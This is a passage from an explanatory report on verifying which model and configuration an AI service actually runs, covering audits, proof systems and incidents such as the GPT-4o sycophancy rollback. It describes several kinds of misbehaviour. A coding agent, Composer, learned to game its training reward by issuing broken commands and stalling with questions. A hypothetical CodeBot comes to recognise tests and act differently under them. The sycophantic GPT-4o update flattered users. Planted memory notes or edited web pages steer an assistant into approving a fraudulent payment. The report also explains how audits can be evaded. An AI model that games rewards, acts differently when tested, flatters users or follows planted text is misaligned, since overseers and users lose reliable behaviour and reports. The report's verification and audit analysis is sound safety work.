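| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 189, from ten providers | Over four months in 2025 | Each endpoint's earlier answers | 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints |
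| Chauvin and colleagues, B3IT | 53 | 23 days | Each endpoint's earlier answers | 8 changed |

Chance cannot explain the result for the Llama endpoints. Gao and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so 31 honest endpoints should have produced fewer than one failure. They also accepted two common number formats as honest. Some deviations were large. Replies from Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's replies also appear less varied in the samples, which a different sampling rule could cause without any change of model.

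The two later audits can show only that a service changed, not that it was ever the right model. Log probability tracking found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year across the 189 endpoints. The B3IT audit found 8 changes in 23 days, which would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The audits covered different endpoints and applied different rules, so neither figure is a reliable average for the industry. The log probability audit counted a change only when it saw a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so it probably missed smaller changes.

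Of the 37 suspected changes in that audit, 34 affected models with open weights. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and one was on xAI's 14. Customers of an open model still depend on how a provider runs it, even though the published files don't change.

Few suspected changes have been confirmed. One of B3IT's eight detections matches a model change recorded in the provider's public log. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some of the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

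### From a detected change to its cause

The most sensitive tests react to new chips and new software as well as new weights. At one endpoint, log probability tracking flagged a change in which the tokens were different but their probabilities were the same. The provider had probably only altered the tokenizer. Differences between honest providers cause a similar problem. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

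A less sensitive test can leave some harmless changes unflagged. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that flagged a different model 78 per cent of the time and a small change of temperature only 8 per cent of the time. It also flagged a change in reasoning effort 61 per cent of the time. A customer would object to a secretly reduced reasoning budget too, but could not tell from the flag alone whether the model or the reasoning effort had changed.

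An auditor who has samples from the likely substitutes can also estimate which one a service is using and what share of the answers it supplies. Suppose the promised model picks the number 7 in 60 per cent of its answers, a cheaper model does so in 20 per cent, and the service does so in 52 per cent. If the service is mixing these two models, the cheaper one supplies a fifth of the answers. Miao and colleagues combine such evidence from all their prompts. Their method worked well in simulations, but it assumes that the substitute is among the candidates and that the provider hasn't altered the configuration. In their experiments, even minor changes to the configuration made some unchanged models fail the audit.

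### When the provider can recognise the test

A provider could easily recognise a test that sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token, because few customers do this. It could then run the right model only for the tests. Cai and colleagues describe the same attack for well-known benchmark questions. Asking the model for its name is even easier to defeat, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a false one.

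Chauvin and colleagues reply that treating test prompts differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company, but it is less likely to deter an anonymous reseller. Auditors can make test prompts harder to recognize by taking them from their own work, as Gao and colleagues' test allows, but this requires more text and costs more.

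Providers can also make testing more expensive without cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter. Anyone running a test there that needs only one token must now pay for 16.

### Rare substitutions and single answers

A provider is much harder to catch if it uses the changed model for only a small share of requests. If the provider in the yes-or-no example sent one request in ten to the changed model, the share of "yes" answers would rise from 50 per cent to 51 instead of to 60. The auditor would then need about 80,000 answers a month instead of 800.

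Experiments show that partial substitution of a model is hard to detect. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20 per cent of answers from a compressed model into those of the original, model equality testing detected the change no more often than it would by chance. Dima and colleagues did better with far more text, comparing word counts in mixtures of output from two older OpenAI models. With 11,000 texts in each batch, they nearly always detected a difference of 3 percentage points in the mixture. With 22,000, they detected a difference of 2 points 84 per cent of the time, but never a difference of 1 point. An auditor outside a particular group of customers also can't detect interference aimed only at that group.

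Outside tests also cannot certify any particular answer. An audit in March could have shown that the service was behaving like the named model at the time, but not which model wrote the security review.

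## Must a certificate describe the arithmetic that really ran?

A certificate for a particular answer has to describe the computation that produced it, including how the machine rounded its numbers. FlashProve and Sable prove runs of an integer model, but commercial services run floating-point models, whose results vary with the hardware and with the batch, the group of requests a server handles together. If a provider serves the floating-point model and proves the integer one, the certificate covers a run that didn't produce the customer's answer.

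Some researchers would solve this by serving the integer model itself, and others by making floating-point runs repeatable to the last bit. Song would accept any floating-point result that lies within a proven rounding error.

### Serving the integer model

If the provider serves the integer model, the certificate describes exactly what ran. Serving the 16-bit model and using the integer model only for the proofs doesn't work, because the two soon produce different words. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model ranks a different next token first from the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout. It is therefore unsurprising that all 192 of FlashProve's test replies contained mismatches. Ticong describes these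 as a compatibility problem, so they don't suggest that anyone substituted a model.

FlashProve's looser policy tolerates some of these differences, but as Ticong points out, a reply that passes it could have come from somewhere else.

Serving the integer model reduces accuracy somewhat. One measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, the 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.15 and Sable's integer version scored 5.58, which is 8.3 per cent higher. The table gives Solberg's results for three models, with the 16-bit score in brackets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

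| Integer version of | Increase in perplexity | Same top token as 16-bit | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% (83.2%) | 88.0% (88.6%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% (81.8%) | 92.2% (93.9%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% (79.6%) | 91.4% (92.7%) |

The two Qwen3 models stay within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, even though their top token differs at more than a tenth of positions. Ordinary text often has several reasonable next words, so a small error can change the top token without making the text worse. On exam questions, one answer usually scores clearly above the others. In a sample of MMLU questions, Qwen2.5's top answer typically led the next by 8.3 units of score, making it about 4,000 times as likely. The integer arithmetic changed that lead by only about 2 units. The Qwen3 models' typical leads were below 6 units, so errors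 of the same size changed more of their answers.

The arithmetic can also change how a model writes. On GSM8K, the 16-bit Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, and the integer version began 527 that way. An ordinary 8-bit version did so in 324 answers, so the change isn't limited to integer models built for proofs.

Much of the accuracy loss may come from Sable's choice of number formats. In the same tests, a common 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 had a perplexity only 1.6 per cent above the original's. Solberg found that using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, would remove 37 per cent of the integer model's gap. Solberg estimates that proving would then take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384. On the Qwen3 models, dividing the existing precision better between queries and keys removed 23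 and 53 per cent of the gap with no extra proving work. The loss therefore looks reducible, although Solberg has not found what causes most of the remaining gap on Qwen2.5.

Speed is a smaller problem. Sable's serving engine generates 27.5 tokens per second for a single user of Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 25.3 for a standard 8-bit server and 21.0 for a 16-bit one. With 32 requests at once, it runs at 79 per cent of the 8-bit server's speed, and users wait 2.7 times as long for the first token.

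An integer model may also have no defined result for some inputs, because an intermediate number can exceed the range the proof allows. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 deliberately strange sequences of 4,096 tokens. Someone who knows the weights might still find one, and the server would have to refuse it. If the model is open, the customer can run the integer model to check whether the refusal was justified.

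### Making floating-point runs repeatable

Floating-point runs are easier to repeat than is commonly thought. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified serving software. The results were identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also gave identical results. Changing the batch size could change a result, but changing the contents of the other requests in the batch never did.

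Cankaya found one source of real randomness. Certain programs that handle weights compressed to integers add partial results in whatever order the processor's units finish them. Most modern serving software avoids this.

Batch size matters because the software chooses among many kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, according to the size of the job. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100. A kernel that adds them in one pass gets running totals of 100, 100 and 0. When there are few requests, the software may choose a kernel that splits the sum in two to keep more of the chip busy. The halves come to 100 and −99.6, which add up to 0.4. Each kernel gives the same result every time it adds these numbers, but the customer's answer depends on which kernel the software chose.

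A batch-invariant kernel splits the sum the same way for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published such kernels in September 2025, and Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20 per cent. In the more recent technical report on DeepSeek-V4, from April 2026, DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its kernels overall and negligible overhead for those that generate text. If this holds on other companies' systems, overhead is no longer a serious objection to batch-invariant serving.

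A provider could also keep its ordinary kernels and record one extra number at each step, the batch size. If the server mixes requests it is still reading with replies it is already generating, the record must also include their lengths. Cankaya considers the overhead negligible. But such a record reveals how busy the service was, and according to Song, a public certificate must not disclose the composition of a batch. This approach therefore suits a confidential audit better than a certificate for every customer.

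Neither approach makes different types of GPU produce the same results. The circuits that multiply matrices add several products at once, and how many they add and which digits they discard depend on the chip. GPUs also approximate exponentials and square roots with built-in tables. Software cannot change these rules, so an auditor with an H100 may get different results from a provider's A100, even if both run the same program. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, from version 11.8 to 12.1 also changed one model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 per cent.

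Cankaya deals with the hardware difference by imitating each GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the imitation reproduced the main blocks exactly on four types of GPU. In the test of the attention block, all 71 million numbers compared were identical. The imitation covers only NVIDIA chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, though Cankaya expects it to extend to these models.

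The imitation is slow, but an auditor needs to run it on only a sample of requests. By Cankaya's estimates, about 30 server processors could recheck 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking that many gives a 96 per cent chance of catching a provider that misreports one request in a thousand.

An auditor who can repeat the computation exactly gets a clear pass or fail, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' recomputation has to allow for noise. A provider could use that allowance to hide messages in its choice between nearly tied tokens, or to conceal extra work on a monitored server. Cankaya's method prevents any such change that affects the recorded numbers, but only if the verifier has the model's weights.

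To give the customer of a closed model the same certainty, a provider would need a cryptographic proof that the computation followed the GPU's rounding rules. Solberg notes that such a proof would first have to fix the order of additions in every sum. This would also tie each certificate to a particular type of chip and software version. A provider could avoid depending on the type of chip by enforcing one order of operations on all chips, but this can be slow. Song reports that Verde, a system for settling disputes between providers, uses a library of reproducible operations that slows 32-bit inference on one GPU by 58 to 98 per cent.

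### Accepting a proven rounding error

FlashProve-Next, Song's design, lets the provider keep its floating-point model and ordinary kernels. The proof shows that the recorded numbers differ from the exact results by no more than rounding could explain. Song is an independent researcher, and the only account of the system so far is a single-author preprint from November 2026.

Before the service starts, the provider commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and a "rounding contract", which limits how far each operation may depart from its exact result. While the model writes a reply, the server records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. The provider commits to this record when the reply is finished. A hash of the commitment and the reply then selects a sample of token choices and a sample of blocks, which are small pieces of the computation. Blocks that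 take more computing are more likely to be selected.

For each selected block, the proof uses the recorded inputs to calculate the exact result and the largest rounding error an honest computation could produce. Suppose a block has weights of 0.75 and −0.30 and recorded inputs of 1.5 and 0.8. The exact result is 0.885. Storing it in the 16-bit format that most models use can change it by at most 1 part in 256, or about 0.0035. The GPU stores 0.8867, so the error is within that limit. If the provider had saved memory by rounding the weight 0.75 to 0.7, the result would be 0.81, and the error would be more than 20 times the limit.

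The limit must depend on the numbers the block adds. When large terms nearly cancel, as in the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100, the rounding error can be as large as the result. A limit set at a fixed percentage of the result would therefore reject honest runs.

Each block's check starts again from the recorded inputs, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating. Song also tried checking whole layers, but the worst-case errors multiplied until the proven limit was more than 10^48 times the layer's effect on the data, so almost any false result would have passed. A provider cannot avoid the block checks by recording different inputs for the next block, because the recorded output of one block is also the recorded input of the next.

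In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest blocks passed. When Song replaced the 16-bit weights with 8-bit or 4-bit versions, the blocks that failed accounted for 68 per cent of the computation. Counting later steps that depended on them raised this to 100 per cent.

### How much cheating the tolerance allows

Besides rounding differences, FlashProve-Next's default settings tolerate faults in just under half of the computation and wrong choices for just under half of the tokens. Song chose these thresholds because the common ways to save money affect most of a run. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically every block wrong.

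Stricter thresholds need more samples, partly because the provider can retry until the hash selects only good blocks. If half of the blocks were bad and the proof checked 20, each attempt would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a computer could easily make a million attempts.

Song therefore chooses the number of samples k so that

Q(1 − s)^k ≤ ε

where s is the share of bad computation, Q the number of attempts and ε the accepted chance of fraud. With s at one half, Q at 2^64 and ε at 2^-40, k must be at least 104. Allowing for other possible errors raises it to 105. The proof needs this many samples from the processing of the input, the generation of the reply and the choice of tokens, or 315 in total.

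| Bad share that may pass | Samples | Proving time compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 times |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 times |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

If the customer supplies the random choice after the provider has committed to its record, 153 samples are enough for a weaker guarantee. But the customer must take part at that moment, and other people can verify the proof later only if they trust the customer's record of the exchange.

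Song also found a way to cheat that the block checks miss. A provider can skip half of the layers and record zeros as their inputs. Every such block passes because zero times any weight is zero. Skipping them saved 38 per cent of the computation, but only about 0.01 per cent counted as bad. Song's correction also counts computation as bad if it depends on a bad block up to three steps earlier. The preprint gives two figures for the corrected share, 38 and 98.7 per cent, and only the higher one would fail the default threshold.

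Long inputs create a further problem, because attention gives tiny weights to many earlier tokens. A provider that ignored those tokens might change the result by less than the rounding limit. In a test at 32,768 tokens, a cheater who knew in advance which tokens mattered least could have saved 52 to 55 per cent of the computation. Recording one more number for each attention calculation reduced the saving to between 33 and 37 per cent. These are upper limits, since a real cheater would have to guess which tokens to ignore, but they weaken the claim that any computation that passes the check is nearly the full one. Song leaves such savings outside the guarantee and asks providers to publish the possible saving for each model.

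### When an honest provider cannot produce a proof

A method that sometimes rejects honest runs inconveniences customers. Each missing proof also reveals something about the model's hidden numbers, because whether a run passes depends on them.

Suppose an attacker knows that a service uses one of two secret system prompts. With the first, rounding makes the proof for a certain request fail once in a million times, while with the second it never fails. If the service uses the first prompt and the attacker sends the request a million times, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one proof will be missing. A single missing proof identifies the prompt, even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing.

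A failure can also reveal information about other customers' traffic, because the number of requests in a batch affects rounding. Song points out that announcing an outage after each failure would not help, because the announcement would reveal the same information.

Song's general target of one failed certificate in about a million responses can therefore allow for crashes and other faults unrelated to the secrets, but not for any rounding failures. So Song derives the limits from the worst possible rounding error instead of from typical runs. An honest run then always passes, as long as the kernels obey the rounding contract.

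That condition is easy to break. With the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used program for running models, some kernels stored partial sums less precisely than the contract allowed. Song tested 3,024 rows in the affected matrix products of one small model, and 2,268 exceeded the limit, by up to 31 times. Correcting the settings reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7 per cent. Song does not claim strict secrecy if the kernels break the contract.

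### What FlashProve-Next still lacks

The full set of 315 samples has so far worked only on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The proof for a 152-token exchange took 3,878 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the inference. That version traced dependencies back one step instead of three. A newer version took 570 seconds with 153 samples on a faster GPU. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Song used only six samples, which is enough to test the software but not to catch a determined cheat. A test with a 30-billion-parameter model covered isolated parts of the computation, revealed some of the weights and did not connect the result to the reply.

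Recording the run also slows the server. The first version reduced throughput by 53 to 85 per cent. An improved version reduced it by 1 to 13 per cent on the 4-billion-parameter model, and most of the tests missed Song's target of 3 per cent.

Song also has no complete proof that the newer version hides what it is meant to hide, and no proven limits on rounding error for some newer forms of attention. Fully hiding the model's architecture is left for future work. A computer has checked many of the mathematical arguments, but it has not checked that the program builds the equations those arguments assume. The design is a serious proposal for closed models, but a provider could not yet rely on it.

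### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The case for integer models depends on whether better number formats can make them nearly as accurate as the 8-bit models that companies already serve. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two on the same large models, using long reasoning tasks and real conversations as well as exams, and report the proving time for each format. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers have published no task benchmark, so its effect on answer quality is unknown.

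Repeatable floating-point serving lacks an independent measurement of its speed. Such a measurement should compare ordinary kernels, batch-invariant kernels, and ordinary kernels with recorded batch sizes on the same commercial workload. A second test should check whether auditors can reproduce the results after the provider changes its chips or software.

For rounding tolerance, researchers need to find out how much computation a skilled cheater can save while still passing and giving useful answers, both at different context lengths and with stricter thresholds than the default. They also need to run prompts designed to cause rounding failures on the engines that companies actually use, since even a very low rate of honest failures would undermine the secrecy of the weights and prompts.

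## How models change after deployment and what each change does to a certificate

A certificate ties one answer to commitments the provider published earlier. How a change to the service affects its certificates depends on which part of y = F(W, c, x, r) changes. New weights change W, and a new system prompt changes c, the configuration. A note in the assistant's memory becomes part of x, because the model reads it along with the request. The table applies when the verifier still holds the old commitments.

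| Change | What becomes wrong | What stays right | What certificates often leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled updates, quick fixes, training on user feedback | The root of W | c and x | How far the behaviour has moved |
| A customer's fine-tuned adapter | The adapter entry in c | The root of the base model | The data behind the adapter |
| Number format | The format entry in c, and usually the root of W | x | The effect on quality |
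| Kernels and chips | The last digits of the results | W, c and x | The order of additions |
| System prompt, reasoning budget | Their entries in c | W and x | What the hidden instructions are |
| Router or safety filter | W and c, for the requests it diverts | Everything, for other requests | The rule for diverting requests |
| Memory, retrieved documents, tool results | Nothing | W, c and x | Where the added text came from, and whether any is missing |

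Memory is the awkward case, because every field of the certificate stays correct while the assistant starts to behave differently.

### One service over a week

Suppose a small company uses an AI assistant to check its invoices. Every day the bookkeeper asks whether to pay the same invoice, which names a new bank account for a familiar supplier. On Monday the assistant advises phoning the supplier first, since a changed account is a common sign of fraud. The company saves Monday's commitments and checks every later answer against them. Each day brings a different change, which the provider undoes overnight.

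| Day | Change | Check of weights only | Check of weights and configuration | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | Passes | Passes | Phone first |
| Tuesday | The service moves to another type of chip | Passes if it allows for rounding | Passes if it allows for rounding | Phone first |
| Wednesday | The system prompt limits replies to ten words | Passes | Fails | Pay |
| Thursday | A safety filter sends questions about bank accounts to a smaller model | Fails | Fails | Pay |
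| Friday | The provider serves weights trained on users' ratings | Fails | Fails | Pay |
| Saturday | The assistant's memory contains the note "This supplier is fine" | Passes | Passes | Pay |
| Sunday | The assistant reads the supplier's web page, which a fraudster has edited | Passes | Passes | Pay |

On Tuesday the advice is the same, but a check that requires identical arithmetic can fail because the new chip rounds differently. On Wednesday the short reply leaves out the warning, and only a check that covers the configuration catches the change.

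The failures on Thursday and Friday correctly show that different weights ran. They don't show that the advice got worse, since an improvement would change the root too. An honest provider would publish new commitments on both days, and the certificates would pass against them. The company would then know that the model had changed, but not whether to trust the new one.

At the weekend every check passes, because the committed model did give this advice on this input. To find the note or the false account number, the company would have to read everything the model read.

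### New weights under an old name

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the new weights in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

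Certificates would have shown a new root from Thursday, the same root with a new prompt from Sunday night, and a mix of the old and new roots on Monday. A customer who checked only the weights would have missed Sunday's change.

The certificates could all have been valid, too. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, although some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. A certificate would have shown customers that there was an update, but none of these details. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle.

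Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, has changed its weights far more often. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer works. In a simplified version of its training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

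Training therefore pushes the model to make suggestions that have more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance, and otherwise to show nothing. The method needs users' reactions to the current weights, so Cursor has to deploy each new set before it can compute the next. When Jain wrote, a round took 1.5 to 2 hours and the service handled over 400 million requests a day, so each set of weights would have handled about 25 to 33 million requests.

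Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can serve new weights as often as every five hours. That pace would produce nearly 150 versions in a month. If an outside evaluator took two weeks to test one version, Cursor would have released about 67 more by the time the test was finished.

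Cursor runs its own tests before each deployment, but training still produced unwanted habits. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and they changed the reward. Certificates for all of these versions could have passed.

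Certification is still possible when a model is updated often. FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to a 400-billion-parameter model, which would fit into a five-hour update cycle. But a new root is less useful to a customer if nobody outside the company has had time to examine the model behind it.

Fine-tuning for a particular customer often leaves the base model alone. For each weight matrix W that it modifies, a low-rank adapter supplies two thin matrices, B and A, and the service computes with

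W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536. A thousand customers can therefore share one base model and each get a different assistant. If the provider adds BA to the stored weights, the root changes. If it keeps the adapter separate, the base model's root stays the same. A cryptographic proof that covers only W would then fail, because W alone doesn't produce the answer. An attestation that covers only the base model's files would still pass if the attested program is allowed to load adapters from elsewhere.

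### The same weights on different machines

Errors in how the provider runs a model can also change its answers, even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of poor answers from Claude models entirely to infrastructure faults. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

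The first fault began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. A user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than others.

Random checks of the configuration would have found the fault quickly on Anthropic's own service. An auditor needs about 370 checks, by the detection formula, for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of answers, and 18 checks if it affects 16 per cent. On Google's cloud, the same fault affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests, so an auditor would have needed more than 700,000 checks for the same chance.

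A second fault, from 25 August, put the stray Thai and Chinese characters into some English replies. A third affected the step that finds the most likely tokens. It followed an attempt to fix an older problem, in which two parts of the program stored the same scores with different precision. Suppose one part finds that the highest score is 5.014, and a second part keeps only tokens that score at least that much. If the second part stores only three digits, it records the best token's score as 5.01 and discards that token.

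Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top scores. For some batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results. Whether the errors appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

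The weights' root would have been correct throughout. A proof that covered the sampling rule would have failed for the faulty replies. An attestation would probably have passed, because the machines were running the software Anthropic had released. Recompiling the source code with the same compiler would have reproduced the fault. Recomputing the replies on another type of chip would have revealed the Thai characters at once, but a rerun on the same chips might or might not have repeated the error, depending on the batch.

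Certificates could have helped Anthropic too. Its own evaluations missed the faults, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. A failed certificate would have identified the request and server involved without anyone having to read the conversation.

### Instructions, reasoning and safety filters

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, and Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. Grok's developer, xAI, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

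A certificate that covered only the weights would have passed that morning. If xAI had also committed to the prompt, the person who changed it would have had to publish a new commitment or let the certificates fail, and customers could have noticed either. xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, where people can read them but can't tell whether the server uses them. If each certificate contained an unsalted hash of the prompt, anyone could compare it with the hash of the published file.

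In the spring of 2026 users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is a program that gathers the user's request, instructions and earlier work, and sends them to Anthropic's API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning had made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
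- On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every turn. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final reply. A broader set of tests later included one in which quality fell by 3 per cent, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

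Anthropic says that its API was unaffected, so certificates from the API would have passed throughout. They would have shown the right weights, the effort setting that the program requested and the exact text that it sent. But the user had not written that text and in most cases had not chosen the setting. To protect the user, a certificate must also cover the program that assembles the request. Outsiders found symptoms without certificates, in one case by analysing 6,852 session files (InfoQ, 2026).

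A service can also secretly change a model for selected requests only. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which appeared in June 2026. According to the card, if a filter detected work on advanced AI development, the service would make its answers less effective without telling the user. The card lists three methods, and each would affect a different part of the certificate. Changing the prompt alters the system-prompt entry. Fine-tuning a small number of weights would normally alter the adapter entry. The third method is a steering vector, a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. It doesn't change the weights or the prompt, so only a certificate that covers the computation graph would reveal it.

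Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would have needed about 10,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding an affected answer. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible.

Even a certificate for every answer might not have exposed the weakened settings. A provider could treat the filter and those settings as parts of one configuration and commit to it in advance. The weakened answers would then match the committed configuration, and a hiding commitment would keep the rule secret. Customers also need to know what the provider has promised about the configuration. Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole deployed system behaves, because a document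 about the model alone doesn't cover what the company adds around it. Certificates could show that the configuration hadn't changed since the company published its spec, but someone would still have to check that the configuration matched the spec.

### One answer from two models

Visible filters raise the simpler question of which model answered. *Refusals and fallback* explains how Anthropic's API can pass a declined request to another Claude model. The response names the model that answered and marks where the switch happened. Customers currently have to trust this information, but a certificate could confirm it.

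The switch can also happen in the middle of an answer. If the customer is receiving the text as the model writes it, the second model continues from what the first has written. The certificate then needs two statements:

y₁ = F(W₁, c₁, x, r₁), where the filter cuts off y₁

y₂ = F(W₂, c₂, x followed by y₁, r₂)

A reply that stops too early normally fails certification, so this certificate must also show that the filter stopped the first model. If the customer asked for the whole reply at once, the API discards y₁ and the second model starts from x. The same request can therefore have two different correct certificates, depending on how the customer asked to receive the text.

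These switches can affect benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw Fable 5 hand over to an older model on about 8 per cent of tasks in its index. Another evaluator, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 at 93 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions when the older model answered those Fable 5 declined, and at 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic can also retune the filters at any time, so the share of answers from each model can change even if neither model's weights do.

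### Learning and remembering

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the general problem. Today's evaluators test a model with fixed weights, and their results apply until the developer releases the next version. If a model keeps learning from its users, its weights soon differ from the ones evaluators tested. These changes happen without anyone deciding to release a new version, so evaluators have no signal for when to test again.

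The argument is based on a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from daily use. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users object when it refuses a request, and because most of them have good reasons, it gradually refuses less often. It might also come to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. All of this can happen without an attack. What the model learned in safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, so further learning can overwrite it.

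Testing the model continuously would not fully solve the problem, because the model might learn from the tests as well.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself considers continual learning in the most advanced models some way off. Cursor's Composer did pick up bad habits from live use, which is real evidence for part of the argument. But Cursor still releases separate versions and tests each one before release. Outsiders' evaluations of Composer go out of date fastest, because outsiders can't repeat them every five hours.

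The argument explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval, because they leave the weights unchanged and the provider can delete a harmful document. These are good reasons to think memory is easier to repair, but they don't show that an evaluation stays valid as memory grows. Suppose evaluators test an assistant with an empty memory and find that it refuses to write attack code. Six months later, its memory contains twenty notes about a user's legitimate security work. The weights are the same, but the evaluators never tested the assistant with those notes in its input, and it may no longer refuse.

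The limited published evidence suggests that changes to memory or context can change how a deployed model behaves. OpenAI saw cases in which a user's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. The Claude Code bug removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive even though its weights had not changed. Anthropic says its filters examine memory, search results and files as well as the latest message, so a saved note could even change which model answers.

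Fixed weights still give evaluators some advantages when only a model's memory changes. They can test the model with many sample memories before release, although they can't cover all the memories that users will create. The provider can return the model to exactly the state that was tested by clearing the memory. If each user has a separate memory, a bad note affects only that user, whereas training the weights on bad feedback affects everybody.

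For certificates, however, memory is the harder problem. When further training changes the weights, their root changes too, and a customer who compares roots can see that an old evaluation may no longer apply. If only the memory grows, the root stays the same and the certificate passes as before. A customer could see the change only if the certificate included a separate commitment to the memory, but that commitment would change after nearly every conversation.

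### Why a version name is not an identity

A name such as "GPT-4o" identifies a product, and the company can change what the product runs. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the name. Weights under the same name also differ between users during a trial, and between servers during a gradual release or withdrawal.

Providers usually promise not to change the weights of a model with a dated name, but they can still change how they run it. Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic admitted that new serving software had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The version number didn't change when the problem began or ended.

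One model can also have several names, for example when resellers offer it under their own brands. An auditor who records only a name therefore can't later show what was tested.

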